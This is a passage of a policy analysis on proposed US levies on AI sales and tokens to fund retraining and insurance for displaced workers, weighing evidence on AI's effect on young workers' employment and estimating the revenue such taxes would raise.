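Ostertag expects a tax on computing power to raise costs for companies that use AI to develop drugs, forecast the weather or detect fraud, and to discourage small firms most. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, quotes the economist Brian Albrecht, who calls such a tax "about as bad as a tax can be," partly because the cost builds up at each stage of production. Michel also expects workers to bear much of the cost eventually, because companies that invest less in equipment pay lower wages. Gordon and Patel note that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike.

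All of these costs depend on the tax rate, and opponents seldom discuss low rates. Michel argues that the tax base is too small because even a 100 percent tax on AI spending wouldn't cover the federal deficit, but all of the worker funds need far less money than that.

Michel's argument about payroll taxes is better. Casar says these taxes reward automation, but Michel replies that employers pass their half on to workers through lower pay. Without the tax, competition for staff would push a $60,000 clerk's salary up to about $64,590, so the clerk would cost the insurer the same to employ as before. If Michel is right, the payroll tax gives the insurer little extra reason to choose AI over the clerk. But the Treasury still loses the tax revenue when the clerk goes, and the insurer has no reason to consider that loss.

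A special tax also gives companies a reason to lobby over definitions. "What counts as one robot?" Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, asked Bloomberg Government. The definition in the statute would determine who pays. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has urged billionaires to support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." His advice assumes that the people who pay the tax will help design it. But ordinary taxes have the same weakness, since Microsoft and Amazon got their biggest tax breaks through the general corporate income tax. Congress could also spend the money from a special tax on things other than retraining. Representative Salinas's electricity charge, for example, would send shares of its revenue to toxic waste sites and highways.

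### A tax credit for training employees

Opponents of a levy disagree about what displaced workers should get instead. Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, also oppose new transition programs and say that past ones "have done little to benefit those making the transition." Michel would cut income and payroll taxes along with spending, which helps employed people more than those who have just lost their jobs. He would also end state and federal subsidies for data centers, which many supporters of a levy could accept. Muresianu and Ostertag both want to encourage training, Muresianu by letting companies deduct more of its cost.

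A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead give employers a tax credit for AI training. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a company could subtract 30 percent of its spending on AI training from its tax bill, up to $2,500 per employee per year. The credit would cover accredited courses, in-house training and employees' wages while they attend. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act*, Gottheimer's office presents the credit as a way to teach people to use, manage and build AI systems.

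Suppose an insurer sends a clerk on a $1,500 course and pays $2,500 in wages during it. The credit is 30 percent of the $4,000 total, or $1,200. The insurer can't also deduct that $1,200 as an expense, which adds $252 to its corporate tax, so the government pays a net $948, a little under a quarter of the cost.

The bill gives companies the credit even for training they would have paid for anyway. If the insurer already trains 1,000 clerks a year at $1,000 each, and trains 100 more because of the credit, it collects $330,000, of which $300,000 is for training it had already planned. Each additional $1,000 course therefore costs the government $3,300 in credits, or about $2,600 after accounting for the deductions the insurer loses.

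Many employers already train workers without a credit. Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* (2026) cites a survey in which 57 percent of HR professionals at organizations using AI reported frequent chances for staff to learn new skills. Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which 41 percent of workers said they had received no AI support from their employer in the past year. The surveys covered different groups and questions, but together they suggest that much of the credit would go to companies that already train, while many others would still need persuading to start. Congress could reduce the waste by paying only for spending above a company's past average, much as the federal research credit does.

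A clerk who has already lost a job gets nothing from the bill, because it covers only employees. It also wouldn't help an insurer retrain a clerk as a nurse, because the training has to be in AI. A nonprofit hospital that owes no income tax couldn't use the credit, and a developer with no profits would have to wait until it owed tax. The bill doesn't require employers to keep staff, so an insurer could claim the credit for teaching 20 clerks to use AI and then lay off the other 80. Warner's employer grants, by contrast, require an agreement on keeping or moving workers.

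The bill requires annual reports to Congress on the government's campaign to publicize the credit, but not on whether people who took a course kept a job or earned more.

The credit has no funding source of its own, so other taxpayers would cover it or the government would borrow. Congress could pay for it with a levy. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, has proposed a similar pairing, in which a token tax on commercial AI use would fund apprenticeships.

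### RAISE US and voluntary money

In June 2026, former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana Governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, started a nonprofit called RAISE US to help workers through the transition. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), the nonprofit aims for $1 billion in multi-year commitments and had secured more than half of that by the launch. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation are its anchor partners, and many other companies and foundations contribute.

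RAISE US began in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In Arkansas, it supports an AI-powered platform that guides students and jobseekers toward training and employers. Maryland's projects include service-year jobs in health care and education, and help for displaced workers who want to start a business. RAISE US also plans to work with academic researchers on trials of wage insurance and of short-time compensation, which pays part of workers' lost wages when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs. It has since announced a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association on state AI policy.

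The $500 million is a lot of money for experiments but very little for a national program. The Boston Consulting Group, a contributor to RAISE US, estimated that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. Divided among that many people, the money comes to $20 each. If RAISE US spent all of it on courses at $6,000 each, it could train about 83,000 people. A 3 percent tax on a single developer with $20 billion in AI sales would raise $600 million every year.

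Donors can also stop giving. Multi-year commitments protect the first projects, but a company has no duty to renew them if its finances worsen. Funding could therefore end just as more people need help. A levy's revenue can fall too, though a company can't decline to pay the levy.

Raimondo doesn't present the fund as a substitute for government. She told Boak that she has little hope of bold action from Congress in the next few years and wants states to test ideas that Congress can adopt later. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she said that governors will try new forms of wage support or tax incentives only if someone else provides much of the money. On that view, private donations would fund the state trials, and public money, perhaps from a levy, would then expand the successful programs nationwide.

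The AI companies that donate to RAISE US also help design its pilots, and they might prefer results that favor tax incentives over taxes. RAISE US accepts no corporate money for its Policy Lab, which develops its recommendations, and that should limit the donors' influence. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, also sits on its advisory board.

### Insurance for people who lose their jobs

Insurance spreads the cost of a job loss across people who keep their jobs. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution, the economist Robert Litan sets out a costed plan to insure workers whose jobs are disrupted by AI. A related proposal, *Resilient by Design*, includes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If AI instead caused large and lasting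 joblessness, the government would rely more on an income guarantee.

The cost of any such insurance depends mainly on how many people claim it. If a million people each claimed $7,500 a year in wage insurance, it would cost $7.5 billion a year, or about $47 for each of roughly 160 million American workers. With 10 million claimants, it would cost about $470 per worker. Insurance therefore works well when a few occupations shrink at a time, but gets expensive if many do so at once.

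Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created more than 60 years ago for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, failed to reach many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Insurance reserved for people displaced by AI could miss many of them too, since workers may not know why their job disappeared. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't depend on whether AI caused the job loss, but it generally excludes independent contractors, as Equitable Growth points out, and it doesn't help people who were never hired, such as an aspiring paralegal. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a dramatic upgrade of the unemployment insurance system.

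Muresianu would change how states charge employers for unemployment insurance. Under a rule called experience rating, a company's unemployment insurance tax depends on its layoff record. He argues that this makes companies wary of hiring people they might have to let go, such as a former clerk trying a new career. But the rule also makes layoffs more expensive, so weakening it would help career changers get hired but also make it cheaper to lay workers off.

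Someone has to pay the premiums for any new insurance. A payroll charge would make people more expensive to employ or lower their pay, at a time when AI may already be hurting their job prospects and wages. General revenue would spread the cost more widely, but Congress would have to find the money. A levy could provide some of it, as Wyden intends his data center tax to do.

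## Whether AI is costing jobs, and whether a tax should wait until it does

Opponents of a levy say AI has not yet caused the job losses the money is meant to address. The newest data support them for the workforce as a whole. People in their early twenties who want office jobs are doing worse, though nobody has shown how much of that is due to AI.

### The 19 percent gap

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could take over, then divides them into five groups.

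Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, so the occupations are not in general decline. Employment rose about 6 percent across the sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change among them barely affects the total.

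The gap opened because employers slowed hiring, not because they fired people. The share of young workers who left or lost their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. An insurer that stopped hiring trainee clerks but kept its experienced ones would produce this pattern.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics pushed back as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, since they began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths hardly changed (17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9). But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect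 of higher rates on office employers.

Overhiring during the pandemic explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. That gain was gone by November 2022, and the decline should have stopped there if employers were only correcting their overhiring.

Education is harder to account for. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

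The national gap is also probably smaller than the one in ADP's records. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind the least exposed at ADP's clients but only 2 points behind in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. In other industries, some of the young workers missing from ADP's records may have found jobs at firms that aren't ADP clients.

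The best evidence that AI is partly responsible for falling employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and found that employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks but was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference, but it is still a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge.

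### Why studies from other countries disagree

Employers in France are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but fewer young people are leaving those jobs. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares permanent contracts in more and less exposed occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Contract endings also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Firms that use AI intensively have total employment similar to that of other firms.

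Suppose a French company has 100 young employees and used to hire 30 and lose 30 each year. After changes of that size, it hires about 22 and loses about 23, so its headcount falls by only one or two a year, but applicants have over a quarter fewer openings. Some of those openings would have disappeared without AI, because a company has fewer vacancies when fewer employees leave. But employees may be staying because other jobs are scarce.

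A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is behind the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which makes a weak economy the most likely cause. AI could still have a smaller effect, and a Swedish study described in Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) found roughly this combination. It attributes the drop in job advertisements mainly to the economy, but young people were still losing ground in exposed fields while employment of older workers rose.

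If AI is costing jobs, the effect should show up early in Norway, where 35 percent of workers used generative AI on the job in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. But Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that researchers who used three methods to compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations found no evidence that AI makes the young especially vulnerable.

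These results conflict less than the headlines about them. Exposure is an estimate of what AI could do in an occupation, not a measure of whether employers have bought it or whether staff use it to get more done. The American 19 percent is a gap in the number of people employed, while the French 28 percent is a fall in yearly hires, which can drop a long way before employment does. AI, interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom also affected office hiring at around the same time, and by different amounts in each country. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that date the decline in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain to 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so something else must have started the decline.

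### Tracing one lost job to AI

Job losses are harder to attribute to AI at a single employer. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks. It gets 6 percent fewer claims than last year, and a new AI tool lets each clerk handle 5 percent more claims. The insurer now needs 90 clerks and lets ten go. Without the tool it would have cut six, and with the tool but steady claims it would have cut about five. There is no correct answer to which of the ten lost their jobs to AI. If business had been good, the insurer might have kept all 100 and used the spare time to clear a backlog.

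AI can also destroy jobs at companies that have never bought it. When a translation agency's clients start using AI, the agency loses orders and dismisses its translators, but its records show only that sales fell.

Employers' explanations for layoffs don't settle whether AI is costing jobs either. The French Treasury notes that the first layoffs linked to AI are mainly in finance and IT, and that companies sometimes use AI as a pretext. An executive who cuts 500 jobs would rather tell investors that AI made the jobs unnecessary than admit to having hired too many people. A tax of $10,000 on each AI-related layoff would give the same executive a reason to blame weak sales instead, since doing so could save the company $5 million.

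Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner want large employers to report regularly how AI affects their layoffs and hiring, and the Labor Department to publish the results, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). Such reports would be useful to researchers, but if a tax depended on them, they would mostly reflect how well each company's lawyers could attribute layoffs to causes other than AI.

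A tax on AI sales mostly avoids the problem of determining whether AI replaced workers, but the rule for open-weight models in H.R. 10044 does not. Under that rule, an insurer with ten fewer clerks could argue for years about whether it had used its model to reduce workforce costs.

The same difficulty arises when the government spends the money. If only people displaced by AI could get help, a clerk would have to prove that AI caused the layoff, which even the insurer doesn't know. Warner's worker fund requires no such proof. Some of the help would therefore go to people AI never affected, which seems acceptable, since a clerk who is out of work needs a new job whatever the cause. But this weakens the case for charging AI companies in particular. The more a fund helps everyone who loses a job, the more it resembles ordinary unemployment policy, which general taxes could pay for.

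### When the money would start

Dario Amodei has suggested a tax of 3 percent of AI revenue, which would apply from the first day at the same rate in good years and bad. H.R. 10044 would also tax from the first day, but its rates would rise when unemployment goes above 5 percent on the U-4 measure, which is slightly broader than the official rate.

Senator Brian Schatz's second draft bill has a trigger that applies only after unemployment has been above 5.5 percent for two quarters. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), the trigger would make grant and loan programs, regulators and policymakers give priority to employment, but it may not add any money. His other draft would tax AI revenue to pay for retraining, including a living stipend and health benefits. The comparison below assumes a stronger version of the second draft, in which a worker fund starts spending borrowed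 money at the 5.5 percent threshold.

Suppose AI sales are $100 billion a year and unemployment is 4.4 percent when a banking crisis begins. Over the next year, unemployment climbs steadily to 8 percent and AI sales drop to $90 billion. A flat 3 percent tax then raises $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion, so the fund takes in less just as more people need it. If H.R. 10044's transaction rate has doubled by then, that rate raises $5.4 billion, and AI companies pay for layoffs that the banking crisis caused. The 5.5 percent threshold takes nine months to trigger, by which time unemployment is 7.1 percent. After that it works as ordinary recession aid, and the only problem is the delay.

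Suppose there is no crisis, and employers just hire fewer beginners every year. The ADP figures give a rough idea of the scale. Young people in the two most exposed groups made up less than 6 percent of the sample, and their employment growth fell 21 percentage points short of their peers'. The missing jobs therefore come to at most 1.2 percent of all employment, spread over three and a half years. If everyone who would have held them were unemployed instead, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.4 to about 5.5 percent. But most of them would be in other work, in school or no longer looking. If one in five counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6 percent.

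Neither trigger responds to that, because a graduate who wanted to be a paralegal and now serves coffee counts as employed on both measures. Unemployment rates for young people can miss it too. The rate for 25- to 29-year-olds in the euro area was 8.9 percent in early 2023 and 9.0 percent in early 2026 (ECB 2026), while French employers were sharply cutting back on hiring people of that age for jobs exposed to AI.

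| Design | Recession that AI didn't cause | Slow loss of entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 3% tax from the first day | Raises $2.7 billion, less than before | Raises $3 billion, more if AI sales grow |
| Tax rate rises with unemployment | Raises $5.4 billion if the rate doubles | Raises $3 billion, because the rate stays at 3% |
| Spending starts after two quarters above 5.5% | Starts after nine months | Never starts |

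Even a tax that raises money in the second case helps only if its spending rules cover the people affected. Senator Mark Kelly's minimum unemployment benefit is a share of previous wages, so a graduate nobody has hired would get nothing from it. Warner's fund could pay for that graduate's training, but the Labor Department would have to spot the need from hiring data, because people who have never had a job don't file unemployment claims.

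Congress could choose a trigger closer to the problem, such as the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors now update every month, but that gap would have been a poor trigger so far. Between mid-2020 and November 2022, employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell about 13 points relative to their peers as the pandemic boom faded. A tax set to start after a 10-point fall would have begun before ChatGPT was released. The same threshold applied to the Census Bureau survey, which showed a gap of 2 points by 2024, might not have triggered the tax at all. Figures like these are more useful for deciding who should get training than for setting the tax rate.

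### Acting early or waiting for evidence

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* says that governments could waste resources by overreacting or leave workers without support by preparing too little. Waiting for proof may take a long time. The French Treasury says that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI is still modest. The American data end in June 2026 and the French data in March, and AI has kept improving since.

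A low tax that turns out to be unnecessary does limited harm. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion in annual sales would cost companies and their customers $9 billion over three years, and Congress could repeal it or spend the money on other training. A high tax is much harder to defend on present evidence, because it would change many decisions about AI in order to prevent layoffs that mostly haven't happened.

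If Congress waits and is wrong, getting help to workers will probably be harder than finding the money. Congress borrowed trillions of dollars within weeks when the pandemic began in 2020, but state unemployment offices took months to get benefits to some of the people who qualified, because their staff and computers couldn't handle the claims. GovAI asks whether today's proposed pilots, grants and tax credits could expand quickly enough if AI's effects arrive fast. With or without a levy, Congress could start now on better hiring data, working benefit offices and tested courses, which take years to build and cost little compared with a national program.

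That makes early preparation easier to justify than early taxation. Waiting for unemployment to rise is also riskier if AI harms workers slowly than if it harms them quickly, the reverse of what the usual argument for waiting assumes. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years. If he is right, a 5.5 percent trigger would go off fairly soon, and Congress would hardly need it to notice the problem. A trigger based on unemployment fails when the damage is slow and falls on people who were never hired, which is closer to what the American and French data show so far.

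## How much money a levy would raise, set against what the transition would cost

A 3 percent tax on what Anthropic and OpenAI sell to American customers would raise about $2 billion a year at late-2026 sales levels. That would pay for short training courses for about 250,000 people. After the tax's side effects on other taxes, though, it would replace the payroll taxes on only about 140,000 lost jobs. Taxing sales by Google, Microsoft and others would raise the total. AI revenue changes so fast that any estimate will soon be out of date, though the method behind it should last longer.

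### From sales to revenue

The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) are Congress's official revenue estimators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models*. CBO normally publishes an estimate once a full committee approves a bill, and neither Casar's H.R. 10044 nor Kelly's bill has reached that stage. An outsider can still estimate the revenue by following roughly the same steps as the official estimators.

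Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI a year to American customers and Congress taxes those sales at 3 percent. The tax would raise $300 million a year if sales stayed the same. But some customers will buy less, and others will switch to AI that the tax doesn't cover. If taxable sales drop by 6 percent, to $9.4 billion, the tax would raise $282 million.

That $282 million comes out of the developer's profit, its customers' profits or wages. The government would have taxed part of that income, so it loses some income and payroll tax revenue. JCT has long assumed that this loss is about 25 percent of what a new excise collects, though the percentage, which it updates regularly, has been slightly lower since Congress cut tax rates in 2017. At 25 percent, the government loses about $70 million in other revenue, for a net gain of about $212 million.

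The 25 percent figure is an average for the whole economy, and AI developers are not typical companies. If a loss-making developer absorbed the tax, it would report a bigger loss, but its income tax that year would not fall. If the developer instead raised its prices to cover the tax, a customer such as an insurer would deduct the added cost from its profit and save 21 percent of it in income tax. The scorers would probably still use the average.

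A worker fund would normally receive the full $282 million, just as the Highway Trust Fund receives the full fuel tax. The rest of the budget would absorb the $70 million loss, so Casar could accurately quote a figure for his fund a third higher than JCT's figure for the budget.

### What AI companies sell

The best revenue figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before listing its shares in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. Four quarters at the latest level would total $67.8 billion.

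Anthropic also publishes a higher number, a "run rate" of about $81 billion at the end of October. The company calculates it by adding 28 days of usage fees times 13 to a month of subscription fees times 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The run rate is more up to date than the quarterly figure, but a single busy month can inflate it.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion at an annual rate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By the end of November, its own annualized figure was $50 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The two developers' combined annual revenue is therefore about $108 billion based on the quarterly figures and $131 billion based on the run rates.

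Google, Microsoft and Amazon are much harder to include. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent in the third quarter, but it covers ordinary storage and computing as well as AI. Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI business had passed $13 billion a year, but that figure is now too old to be much use. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $45.98 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon doesn't say how much of it came from Anthropic. Adding all of that would nearly triple the tax base, mostly with sales that either aren't AI or are already in Anthropic's figures.

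Suppose an insurer buys Anthropic's Claude through Amazon for $100, and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic can report the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost, or it can report only $80 as revenue. Adding Amazon's $100 to Anthropic's $100 in an estimate would count the same sale twice. Anthropic also pays Amazon for the computers that run Claude, and the $100 has to cover that cost.

This affects a large part of the market. About 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the prospectus. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic appears to count some cloud sales in full, while OpenAI treats some differently. If OpenAI counts only its own share when Microsoft sells its models, the $108 billion leaves out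 Microsoft's share.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If the levy covers only sales to American customers, and OpenAI's sales split the same way as Anthropic's, the $108 billion falls to $72 billion. OpenAI's American share could easily be lower, since people use ChatGPT all over the world.

### Estimates at 2, 3 and 10 percent

The table assumes that each percentage point of tax reduces taxable sales by 2 percent, which is a guess. The last column repeats the calculation using both companies' worldwide sales at their latest run rates, to show the result if Congress also taxed exports.

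| Tax rate | Tax on $72 billion, no response | Received by the fund, after lost sales | Gained by the government, after the 25% offset | Government's gain on $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3% | $2.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | $7.2 billion | $5.8 billion | $4.3 billion | $7.9 billion |

H.R. 10044 sets a transaction rate of 3 percent while unemployment is low, and DuckDuckGo's Gabriel Weinberg proposed a 10 percent surcharge. The 10 percent rate is more than three times as high but would raise less than three times as much, because more customers would leave.

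The table covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest developers. It also leaves out software companies that build products on other companies' models, though H.R. 10044 might tax them too. At a 3 percent rate, each additional $10 billion of American AI sales would add about $210 million to the government's gain. If all the omitted companies together sold as much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the gain would double to about $3 billion.

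A tax on the sale of AI services wouldn't necessarily apply to advertising revenue, although Kelly's tax on digital advertising would. An OpenAI spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that its "advertising business is scaling rapidly," and OpenAI's revenue may already include some of that money. If OpenAI moves toward free chatbots funded by ads, more of its income will fall outside an ordinary AI sales tax.

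### What falling prices do to each kind of tax

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). For example, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

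Suppose Congress charges 10 cents per million tokens when a million tokens cost $2, which is initially equal to a 5 percent tax. The table shows what happens to the charge and the tax if the token price then falls 13-fold every year.

| Years later | Price per million tokens | 10-cent charge as a share of the price | A 5% tax, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | 5% | 10 cents |
| 1 | 15.4 cents | 65% | 0.8 cents |
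| 2 | 1.2 cents | 845% | 0.06 cents |

The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes a reply by the writer Dave Friedman, who argued that a fixed rate would soon be either confiscatory or worthless, depending on whether Congress adjusted it. Friedman says token prices fall 200-fold a year, much faster than Epoch estimates the cost of a given result falls.

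Neither number describes what a typical customer pays, because customers don't keep buying the same result. Many move to better models as they come out and pay more per token. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the difference. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That lowered third-quarter revenue by a little over 3 percent, from what would have been about $17.6 billion. At that pace, a fixed charge would take years to become punitive for the average customer.

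A flat tax of 10 cents per million tokens would be punitive for simple work. An insurer that drafts form letters with a small model at 15 cents per million tokens would pay a 67 percent tax, while a drug company that uses a top model at $20 per million would pay 0.5 percent. Although some supporters of a levy might like a tax that falls hardest on routine clerical work, it would give the insurer a strong reason to run an open-weight model instead.

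A percentage tax avoids this because its revenue depends on spending. Spending can still rise or fall when prices drop. If the price drops 13-fold and customers use five times as many tokens, spending and tax revenue both fall by 62 percent. So far, use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

### What a million lost jobs would cost

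A job that pays $70,000 generates $10,710 a year in payroll tax, so if a million such jobs disappear, the government loses $10.7 billion a year. A 3 percent levy would have to apply to $357 billion in sales to raise that much. Allowing for lost sales and the fall in other taxes, the figure rises to about $506 billion, seven times the $72 billion in the estimate above.

A single worker on $70,000 also pays roughly $6,600 in federal income tax, which brings the loss to about $17.3 billion. Employers would save money, though, and the government would tax some of the savings. If AI did each job for a fifth of the wage, or $14,000, the employer would save about $61,000 per job, including its share of payroll tax. If employers kept all of that as profit and paid the full 21 percent on it, corporate tax revenue would rise by $12.9 billion.

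At a 21 percent rate, the extra corporate tax would cover most of the loss, but that is the best case. The 706 profitable corporations that ITEP studied paid 10.4 percent, and at that rate the extra tax is $6.4 billion. Competition would also force employers to pass some of the savings on to customers. And because the corporate tax doesn't go to Social Security or Medicare, Congress would have to transfer the money to replace what those programs lose.

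Employers would pay $14 billion for the AI that replaced the million workers. A 3 percent levy on that would raise $420 million, about 4 percent of the lost payroll tax. Even if the AI cost as much as the workers' wages, the levy would recover less than a fifth of that tax. So a levy at this rate can't pay for displacement out of the sales that cause it, and most of the money has to come from customers who use AI without replacing anyone.

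The research organization MDRC estimated that WorkAdvance, a group of short, single-industry training programs, cost between $5,000 and $7,000 per person in the mid-2010s. Year Up, a yearlong program for young adults, cost about $28,000 per person. Prices have risen by more than a third since then, so current costs are closer to $8,000 and $40,000.

The next table also includes the cost of three kinds of support from earlier proposals. Kelly's minimum benefit would add $13,250 for someone who earned $70,000 and would otherwise have received $500 a week from the state. The public job is 30 hours a week at $20 an hour, and the cost includes only wages.

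| Help for one worker | Cost per worker | Cost for a million | Workers covered by $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance for half of a $15,000 pay cut, one year | $7,500 | $7.5 billion | 267,000 |
| Short industry training | $8,000 | $8 billion | 250,000 |
| Kelly's addition to unemployment benefits | $13,250 | $13.3 billion | 151,000 |
| Public job, one year | $31,200 | $31.2 billion | 64,000 |
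| Yearlong training | $40,000 | $40 billion | 50,000 |

H.R. 10044 caps training at one-fifth of the money, so $400 million of a $2 billion total could go to training, which would buy up to 50,000 short courses. The remaining $1.6 billion would pay the wages for about 51,000 public jobs, or fewer once health coverage and paid leave are included.

Between 2021 and 2023, before AI could have displaced many workers, 2.6 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is nearly 900,000 a year. If all $2 billion from the levy went to short courses, it could train more than a quarter of that number. A levy could therefore make a real difference to training in normal times, or in a transition that adds a few hundred thousand displaced workers a year.

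A 3 percent levy would raise far too little for the scenarios that worry its supporters most. The Boston Consulting Group's upper estimate is 25 million jobs lost in five years, or five million a year. A short course and Kelly's benefit increase for each of those workers would cost $106 billion a year. To pay for that, the levy would need $3.5 trillion in taxable sales, 27 times what Anthropic and OpenAI now sell worldwide.

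### Khan's 1 percent and other published figures

Sal Khan, founder of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, proposed in a New York Times essay that companies that benefit from AI and automation dedicate 1 percent of their profits to retraining, according to SmarterX's *CEO Proposes 1% Tax on Companies that Profit from AI*. Khan calculates that about a dozen of the world's largest corporations together earn more than $1 trillion a year, so 1 percent would come to $10 billion. The money would pay for a training platform with online courses, skills tests, apprenticeships and coaching.

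For a 1 percent contribution to raise Khan's $10 billion, the companies paying it would need $1 trillion in profit. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earned $414 billion in US profit in 2025, and 1 percent of that is $4.1 billion. Reaching $10 billion would require including foreign profits or companies that have less to do with AI. If the contribution counted as a business expense, companies would deduct it, and the Treasury would lose up to $2.1 billion in corporate tax, offsetting part of the $10 billion.

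AI developers themselves would pay little or nothing. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that the company "remains far off from profitability." Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of its past seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Khan's plan would mostly charge companies that distribute or use AI, many of which are highly profitable.

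Even so, $10 billion is five times what the 3 percent levy would give its fund. It would pay for short courses for 1.25 million people a year. If five million people needed help, each would get $2,000, which might cover online lessons and some coaching but not rent during a course. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, likes the proposal but asks what jobs people would be training for, since nobody knows what work will look like in three to five years.

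Congress could raise about as much from an ordinary tax as from an AI levy. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in roughly $13 billion a year. The increase would apply to every profitable corporation, so nobody would have to decide which ones benefit from AI.

The Tax Foundation estimates that Senator Warner's data center bill would raise around $6 billion a year at first, mostly from tax paid earlier rather than extra tax. That is three times what the 3 percent levy would collect. The estimate is the closest thing to a formal score for any of the 2026 plans.

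### A simulation of a more automated economy

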